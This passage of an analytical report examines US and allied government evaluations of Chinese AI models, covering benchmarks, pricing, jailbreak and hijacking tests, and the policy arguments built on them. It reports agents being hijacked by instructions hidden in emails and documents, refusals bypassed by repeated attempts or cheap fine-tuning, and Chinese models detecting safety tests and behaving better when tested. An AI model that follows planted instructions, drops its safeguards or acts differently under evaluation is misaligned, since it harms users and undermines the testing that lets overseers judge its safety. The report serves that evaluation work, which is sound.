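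The American advantage depends on whether Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, and how soon. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was responsible, but it kept outsiders from examining the weights during that time.

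Testing a model without its weights is harder, as the case of Kimi K3 suggests. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it before then. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, explains that the way the model was hosted limited them to selected tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models.

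The Chinese government may make such cases more common. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through APIs. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so R1 and V3.1 would stay available. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing. But if Beijing refused a licence for a future DeepSeek model, American testers would have to use the company's servers, where DeepSeek could see every prompt and close their accounts.

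## Has the US government's tester also reported results that favour Chinese models?

Yes. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on most benchmarks. In July it reported that no public hijacking attack had worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both results should make CAISI's other findings more credible, because a tester that slanted its reports towards American companies would have little reason to publish either one.

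A finding that favours Chinese models is better evidence of impartiality the less the tester would want to report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest tester would include an unwelcome finding in half its reports and a slanted tester in a tenth. A reader who started with odds of 3 to 1 that CAISI slants its reports should lower them to 3 to 5 after seeing one such finding. But an American security agency has little reason to avoid praising a Chinese model's hacking ability, since the praise also suggests that China is a threat and that the agency's work is needed. The findings on price and security are therefore better evidence of impartiality than those on capability.

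### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. Five weeks later, CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though still behind the leading American models. It beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks and Anthropic's Opus 4 on three, and it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek's V3.1, which understates its result on CVE-Bench, one of the two hacking benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the tasks there and V3.1 solved 36.7%. That is 38% more, on the relative scale that NIST had used for American leads in September. On the other hacking benchmark, Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1, so "modest" is defensible as an average.

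Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship results depended on the language. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, much like DeepSeek's R1-0528, but with only 7% in English, and CAISI found it minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. The customers American officials worry about are outside China, so CAISI deserves credit for reporting that most of them would meet little censorship, although its score may miss refusals. CAISI reported no jailbreak or hijacking results for this model.

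### How CAISI measured V4-Pro's lag

CAISI based its finding that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier on nine benchmarks in five fields. The scores are percentages of tasks solved. CAISI did not report a score for GPT-5.4 mini on ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with that run.

| Benchmark | Subject | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
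| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics competition | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
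| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics competition | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics competition | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

Averaging these columns would treat a point on an easy test as equal to a point on a hard one. CAISI instead used item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models in place of pupils and tasks in place of exam questions. In the version CAISI chose, the probability that a model solves a task is

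p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. One unit more ability raises that to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. CAISI searched for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones that it did not run on V4-Pro. A model that solves 60% of a hard set therefore gets a higher ability than one that solves 60% of an easy set.

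CAISI then rated the models' abilities on a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro got 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4-Pro means about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an American model at V4-Pro's level and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

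### Objections to the eight-month figure

The most detailed criticism came from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter about open models. They argued that CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 account for the large Elo gap. The table supports this, since V4-Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on those three but beat it on four of the other six. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight. CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only hacking benchmark, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only one for abstract reasoning. If the calculation had used only the nine benchmarks in the table, those three would have carried half the weight.

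That isn't necessarily a flaw. Every model in the table scored at least 87% on GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics tests, so those tests could do little to distinguish good models from very good ones. Most of the measured difference between models was bound to come from harder tests.

Brand and Lambert also pointed out that CAISI ran V4-Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and extrapolated the rest, and that it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Neither choice clearly hurts DeepSeek. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, other models' results show how hard each task is, so testing on a fair subset makes the estimate noisier without biasing it downward. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI scored the American models the same way.

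Their objection to the set-up is more serious. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program and a fixed token limit, but developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools. A model that depends heavily on its usual tool will look weaker than it is, and nobody has shown whether this hurts Chinese or American models more. Brand and Lambert also disagree about how close open models are to the frontier, with Brand placing them closer.

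A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, argued more bluntly that American models do best "on benchmarks that only the US government can run". Only the US government can run PortBench, but ARC-AGI-2's semi-private questions belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI's July report lists CTF-Archive as public. V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 39 on CTF-Archive, so the gap would remain without PortBench.

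Eight of the nine benchmarks reappeared in CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, which is consistent with its statement that it had fixed the set in advance. That assessment has a short appendix on the method but doesn't address the critics. Fixing the benchmarks in advance doesn't make them fair, because a tester can usually guess which subjects will suit its own side.

Other estimates are a better check. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It put the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at four months. Estimates vary partly because they depend on which models are treated as equals. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above GPT-5, then eight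 months old, and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. Epoch's uncertainty range for each of these models is about ten points wide. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the high end of recent estimates, but DeepSeek would still be behind if the gap were three or four months shorter.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that Chinese models were losing ground, but CAISI wrote only that the American lead tends to be about eight months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months.

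### V4-Pro's price

The price comparison is the clearest case of CAISI reporting a result unwelcome to the American side, because in September it had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's V3.1. For the V4-Pro comparison, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token than V4-Pro, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule made the comparison harder for DeepSeek, since it removed all the expensive American models that V4-Pro would easily have undercut. Even so, V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

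The range is wide partly because the two companies price tokens differently. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, about a quarter less for output, and only a fifth as much for input the model had recently processed. An agent resends its whole history at every step, so DeepSeek's prices favour long agent tasks over a single long question with a short answer. CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

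AISI found a much larger cost difference when it compared V4-Pro with a more expensive American model, Opus 4.5. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

### GLM-5.2 and the safeguards of DeepSeek V4

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 was its first since September 2025 to report on a Chinese model's safeguards and resistance to hijacking. No attack worked on GLM-5.2 in the hijacking test. CAISI collected 31 public attacks and combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions (emails, calendar events and documents). For each model and combination, it used the attack that had worked best in a separate trial, as an attacker who tested attacks beforehand would.

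CAISI called the safeguard results mixed. Even when jailbroken, GLM-5.2 refused most overtly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to develop exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer counted against a model as much as a right one.

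The same tests included DeepSeek V4 for comparison. CAISI's charts show V4's results, but the text discusses it only as part of a group. CAISI writes that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models tested, and GLM-5.2 also answered fewer of the biology questions. V4 therefore seems to have weaker safeguards than GLM-5.2, but CAISI never published a separate finding about V4's safeguards. Its May evaluation of V4 covered only capability and price. When AISI tested V4-Pro's hacking skills, the model occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals.

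CAISI has published no safeguard test of the newer DeepSeek models. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's updates had no DeepSeek evaluation after V4-Pro, which leaves out V4.1-Flash, the model DeepSeek now serves, and an earlier update to V4-Flash. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, the updated V4-Flash came within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on an independent index.

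### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the allied testers

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, though only for hacking. They found it better than GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report, dated two weeks earlier, had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points means little. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

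The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for triggering alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of this work.

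Testing jointly with an ally makes deliberate distortion harder, because staff of a second government would have to go along with it and that government would risk its own reputation. The UK institute, AISI, also contributed the simulated network, a test that CAISI had not built. But a joint evaluation is still a single test, so separate work by the two institutes is stronger evidence. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and AISI reached the same conclusion with 70 tasks of its own. The two results are not fully independent, because CAISI runs its agents on Inspect, a testing framework that AISI publishes, and a fault in it could distort both. A Chinese reader might also doubt that Britain is neutral.

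*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also ran their own simulated tests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Outsiders can fully check only the GLM-5.3 results.

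Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This supports CAISI's findings on capability, but those findings needed support least, because Z.ai itself had warned that the model was dangerously good at hacking.

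### How the reports changed after September 2025

NIST's September 2025 release quoted the Commerce Secretary, but CAISI's pages on Kimi K2 Thinking, V4-Pro and Kimi K3 quote no politician. The wording also became more careful. The GLM-5.2 assessment often uses "probably" and "appears", and its tables and charts show margins of error, which the September release did not.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 begins each subject with a summary comparing the developer's claims with CAISI's results. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. This format comes close to giving the developer a right of reply, but it covers only claims the developer has already published, and Z.ai had published none on hijacking or safeguards.

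The same assessment states which models had filters on and whether CAISI tailored its attacks to each model, two details that NIST's September summary did not give.

CAISI still chooses which subjects to cover, so its reports could be slanted even if every published number were right. After V4-Pro came out ahead on price, CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had no price comparison. A comparison would probably have favoured GLM-5.2, since AISI found that it cost $6.12 per hacking task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. But the same reports dropped the censorship test, on which Chinese models had done badly when questioned in Chinese. If CAISI had been choosing subjects to embarrass Chinese developers, it would have had good reason to keep that test.

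## What did Washington conclude from the tests?

On 30 September 2025, the day CAISI's evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew the broadest conclusion. In NIST's release, he called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only three foreign models, all from DeepSeek, and had not studied what happens to customers who depend on a foreign supplier. Its results support the narrower conclusion that DeepSeek's 2025 models were much easier to jailbreak than the American models tested, and that agents running on R1-0528 were much easier to hijack than agents running on GPT-5 or Opus 4.

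Members of Congress and think tanks soon took up the results. Some of their arguments follow from what CAISI measured, but many depend on worries about DeepSeek that the tests did not address.

### Misuse, data flows and hidden behaviour

People in Washington often merge the claims that DeepSeek's models are easy to misuse, that they send data to China, and that they contain hidden hostile behaviour, though each claim needs different evidence.

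| Claim | What would show it | What CAISI's 2025 tests add | Does self-hosting remove the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to misuse | Jailbreak and hijacking tests | Strong evidence for the models tested | No, though the operator can add filters |
| Sends data to China | Network traffic, privacy policies, ownership of the servers | Nothing, because CAISI ran downloaded weights | Largely |
| Hidden hostile behaviour | A trigger that reliably causes sabotage, or evidence from inside the company | Nothing, because NIST listed no test for it | No |

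A model only turns text into more text and can't send data anywhere by itself. The software around it determines where the text goes, so this worry applies to DeepSeek's own app and API, not to a self-hosted copy.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, also mixed up different kinds of misuse. In FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), Jack Burnham wrote that testers could easily get the models to comply with "overtly malicious user queries", such as stealing passwords or running malware. In NIST's account, agents did those things when a stranger had planted instructions in their data, and the user had asked for nothing malicious. A company that trusts its staff might ignore the risk Burnham described, but it should still worry about the one CAISI measured.

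### Restrictions on government use

Many of the restrictions came before CAISI had published anything. By 18 February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek through their executive branches, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills to keep it and other Chinese models off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). One state's executive order barred employees from using DeepSeek's AI on government devices and anyone from using it over the state's wireless networks. Such rules make sense as a way to keep state data from reaching DeepSeek, but they would do almost nothing about a criminal who jailbreaks the model at home.

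The federal bills also predate the evaluation or have little to do with it. In June 2025, the leaders of the House China committee proposed barring federal agencies from using AI from any foreign adversary (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). A separate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would require agencies to remove the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. That definition suits a worry about data, but it is much less clear whether it would cover an agency that ran downloaded weights on its own servers.

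Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped CAISI's report would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. But CAISI had not tested the app that officials might install on their phones. The best reason to keep the app off those phones is DeepSeek's privacy policy, which anyone could have read without testing the models.

The most far-reaching restriction is an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dated 24 July 2026, which the government published in the Federal Register on 20 October. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they have, though they can request exceptions. According to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

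EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reported that the department justified the order by citing the risk to sensitive information. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, also did not mention the tests when he welcomed the order. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he called DeepSeek a tool for the Chinese Communist Party "to spy, steal, and subvert export controls".

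However, the order is broader than concerns about data would require. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the notice as also covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An American supplier could build such a product on downloaded weights and run it in the United States without sending DeepSeek any data. Excluding it makes sense only if DHS also distrusts the model itself or would rather not check each supplier's set-up.

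Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's results influenced the decision. DHS acted on a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council "and affiliated evidence". The council reviews both public and non-public information, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), so it could have considered the September evaluation alongside classified intelligence. The order exempts national security systems because DHS decides only for civilian agencies, while the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence can issue orders for their own parts of the government.

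### How think tanks used the numbers

Burnham also used the evaluation to argue for tighter export controls on chips. He concluded that the existing controls were insufficient because DeepSeek had nearly matched American models in science and mathematics and had improved quickly since its earlier versions. CAISI's scores do show that improvement, but not its cause. DeepSeek might have obtained restricted chips, found more efficient training methods, or had good enough chips available to buy legally. Only some of these explanations imply that tighter controls would have slowed it down. The remaining gap in hacking and software engineering could equally be evidence that the controls were working.

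In *Red Lines* (June 2026), Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, repeated CAISI's best-known multiple, writing that agents built on DeepSeek's models obey malicious instructions 12 times as readily as American ones. CAISI had measured this for R1-0528, by then more than a year old, against GPT-5 and Opus 4. It had not reported anything like a 12-fold gap with gpt-oss, which is also American. DeepSeek had since launched V4, and CAISI's evaluation of that model covered only capability and price. Remler's claim would have been accurate if he had used the past tense and named the models.

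The "12 times" figure is also purely relative, so it fits poorly with Remler's main argument that Washington should judge Chinese systems by what they can do and stop concentrating on how far behind they are. He is right that a model capable of running a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. V3.1's 48% rate of sending phishing emails in one set of hijacking tests would have supported his argument better, because a company can judge whether 48% is acceptable without knowing any other model's score.

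Remler mostly recommends gathering more evidence. He wants a classified testing programme at the Department of Energy, testing standards for cloud companies that host untrusted models, and a published Commerce Department assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. When he wrote, the department had published only three assessments, all weeks or months after the models came out. Faster reports would help companies, which often adopt a model soon after its release. But the British and American testers took a week to produce even a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. A three-day deadline would probably suit a preliminary report, with security tests to follow.

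### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the result of a seven-month investigation. It covers Chinese open-weight models in general, with case studies of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

The most useful evidence is about adoption. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, a fact that became public only after an independent developer noticed. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the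 Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures would have missed their use of these models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairmen also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the previous year.

These companies were not sending their customers' conversations to Beijing. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on American servers, and the committees accepted that hosting models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of data going directly to China. The main remaining security worries about this kind of use are misuse and hidden behaviour.

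The chairmen wrote that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The same is true of American models, because no known test can find every input that triggers hidden behaviour in a large model. The chairmen's evidence included research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects, as CrowdStrike reported about R1. An ordinary coding benchmark would have missed this effect, but CrowdStrike found it with a simple experiment and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to do it. The research is a good reason to test Chinese models with unusual prompts, but it is weak evidence that anyone planted the behaviour.

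A better argument is that tests can miss things. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that several Chinese models recognise safety tests and adjust their answers, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on Neo Research's measure of this awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its scores will make it look safer than it is. This could matter a great deal for a model that passes, but much less for R1-0528, which answered 94% of CAISI's malicious requests anyway. American models can recognise tests too.

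The chairmen had stronger evidence of misuse. After breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, they cited public reports that the attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also reported that someone could cut the refusal rate of the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, which many criminals could afford. But this risk comes from publishing weights, so a capable American open-weight model would carry it too.

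Other evidence in the report is unrelated to the models' safety. The committees found a July 2026 tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. They also noted that major American companies were using some of the same model families as Chinese military projects. An army and a company like Airbnb can both download a public model, so the overlap doesn't show how the model behaves on the company's servers.

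The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for the federal ban. They also want an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would have disclosed Moonshot's model to Cursor's customers. They recommend evaluating Chinese models systematically, but the bans would not depend on the results.

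### The case for acting anyway

The best argument for acting on incomplete evidence is that a technology gets more expensive to remove the longer it is in use. In 2012, a House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen think AI could be worse because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products until nobody remembers where it came from.

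The argument does not require proof that a model is hostile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could replace a Chinese model for $100,000 today or for $2 million in five years, when more of its products depend on it. Replacing it now is cheaper on average if the chance of having to remove it later is above 5%. An official could reasonably put the chance that high after seeing CAISI's jailbreak results, China's laws and the state of US-China relations, even if none of these would convince a court.

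But the answer depends heavily on how fast the cost grows. If replacing the model in five years would cost only $200,000, acting now pays off only if the chance is above 50%, even before counting the loss of a cheap, capable model in the meantime. DoorDash's experience suggests that costs vary a lot. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Software is also easier to replace than radio equipment on thousands of towers, provided the company knows which model it is using. A bill of materials would therefore reduce the cost of waiting, whether or not the government bans anything.

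China also has less leverage over companies that depend on a downloaded model than it would if they depended on a supplier's equipment, because the developer can't switch off their copies. The chairmen worry that Chinese companies will tighten their licences, or that Beijing will restrict overseas access to its best models. Either could hurt companies that need the next version, but the copies they already have would keep working.

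### The case that this is industrial policy

The chairmen's first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". The investigators also examined whether American open-weight strategy saves companies from having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the House inquiry politically driven. Hartford had made a similar complaint about CAISI's evaluation a year earlier.

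Washington has also changed its view of the competition but not its advice. In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and Lutnick concluded that Americans should not rely on it. By November 2026, the chairmen were warning that Chinese models were cheap, widely used and close to the frontier, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. They too concluded that Americans should not rely on Chinese models. The two positions may be consistent, because a capable model with weak safeguards is more dangerous than a poor one. But a sceptic can fairly ask what test result would have led to the opposite advice.

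The obvious way to keep easily attacked models out of government would be a security standard for every model, wherever it came from. Such a standard might well admit GLM-5.2, since none of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried on it worked. It might exclude Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which complied with 48 of Cisco's 50 harmful requests. The proposed bans would instead exclude GLM-5.2 and allow Llama 3.1 405B.

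A ban by country makes more sense as a response to the developer's legal position. Remler points out that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and testers can't rule out a hidden trigger. That is a good reason to keep a Chinese model out of a power station's control system, even if the model passed every test. Federal agencies can also buy American models instead, so a ban is a fairly small burden for them. The case is much weaker for a company that uses a self-hosted model to summarise customer complaints, because the possible harm is smaller and the savings may be large. Neither the DHS order nor the House recommendations would ban that use outright.

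## How did the Chinese government, companies and commentators respond?

Neither the Chinese government nor DeepSeek appears to have publicly rebutted any of the best-known American test results, including Cisco's 100% attack success rate against R1, the figures NIST announced in September 2025, and CAISI's estimate that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Chinese officials have objected many times to how Washington treats DeepSeek, but they were responding to accusations about data, military links and the copying of American models. Commentators in China have mostly argued about motives and which country leads in AI.

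There may be a reply that few people noticed. Search engines index few Chinese pages from 2025, and an embassy's emailed comment to a single newspaper is easy to miss. Holidays may also explain some of the silence. Cisco published its findings two days after Lunar New Year and NIST published on the eve of China's National Day holiday, and the foreign ministry suspends its regular briefings during both holidays. But officials and DeepSeek have had more than a year since then to dispute the figures.

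### What officials were answering

The foreign ministry's answers to questions about American restrictions on DeepSeek have barely changed. In March 2025, reporters asked about news that the US Commerce Department had told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices. According to Global Times' *US Commerce dept reportedly mulls DeepSeek ban* (2025), ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology. Nineteen months later, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked her about the Department of Homeland Security's order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. According to ifeng.com, she gave an almost identical answer. The ministry would probably reply this way whether or not an American charge was true, so its replies don't help establish whether the charges are true.

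The defence ministry responded to a different charge in June 2025. An unnamed American official had told Reuters that procurement records linked to the Chinese military mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Jiang (2025), in *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*, described a brief rebuttal in which the ministry's spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, objected to "any slander and smear against the Chinese side".

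The commerce ministry gave the longest response to the Homeland Security order, published in full in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国土安全部发布针对中国企业的联邦采购排除和移除命令通知答记者问* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of using national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, and threatened "all necessary measures" if the order did real harm. It also said that Chinese AI companies provide safe and reliable services to users worldwide, and cited China's Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law.

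This is the closest an official has come to contradicting the tests, since the Chinese word for "safe" also means "secure". But the ministry gave no figures, and the laws it cited cover network security and personal data, not whether a model refuses harmful requests. The department had publicly justified its order by citing the risk to sensitive information, so the ministry had no particular reason to mention jailbreaks.

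### The distillation exchange

The angriest Chinese statements concern distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, senior American officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese companies for distilling American models. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusation lacked evidence and legal basis and was "a classic case of hegemonic behavior". It also alleged a double standard and said it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

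CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note that the ministry rejected the charge while arguing that distillation is common in both countries. These positions are compatible, just as a defendant can deny an act and also argue that it is legal. The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models had followed American ones after very short intervals, which suggests there was little time to copy them. But a short interval doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can add a rival's answers late in training. The objection would be reasonable if the charge were that Chinese companies had built whole models this way.

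On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the charge more formally, alleging that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to Sputnik's *美三机构联合指控中国AI企业“工业规模蒸馏”* (2026), Mao credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation and told Washington to stop its "smears", while the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

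The foreign ministry did not address the allegations about individual companies, as The Next Web noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, and the companies were not known to have publicly rebutted them. A year earlier, however, in a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek had denied distilling OpenAI's models.

Liu Yang (2026) reasonably objected in *三大美国情报机构围剿中国AI，外交部商务部接连回击* that every number in the advisory came from the American side and that no independent source could confirm any of them. He traced the case to Anthropic's allegation in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic owns the records of those exchanges, so outsiders have to trust the company.

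The same objection is much weaker against the jailbreak tests, because any well-equipped Chinese laboratory could try public jailbreaks on R1's weights for itself.

The advisory may also make it harder for China to respond by testing American models. The three agencies recommended that American AI companies quietly alter their responses to suspected distillers. A Chinese laboratory testing Claude's safeguards could easily be mistaken for a distiller. If Anthropic followed the advice, the laboratory could not be sure it was getting the same answers as ordinary customers.

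### Political motive

Lü Xiang, a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in March 2025 that the United States was "in a state of panic over China's AI development". Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's publishing group, built on his remarks in *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025). It argued that whenever China seems about to take the lead in a field, Washington labels it a threat and then tries to hold it back. The newspaper applied this argument to the Homeland Security order in a commentary of 20 October 2026. It wrote that Huawei had become a "security threat" once it built competitive 5G networks and TikTok a "surveillance tool" once it had won over American users, and that DeepSeek was next.

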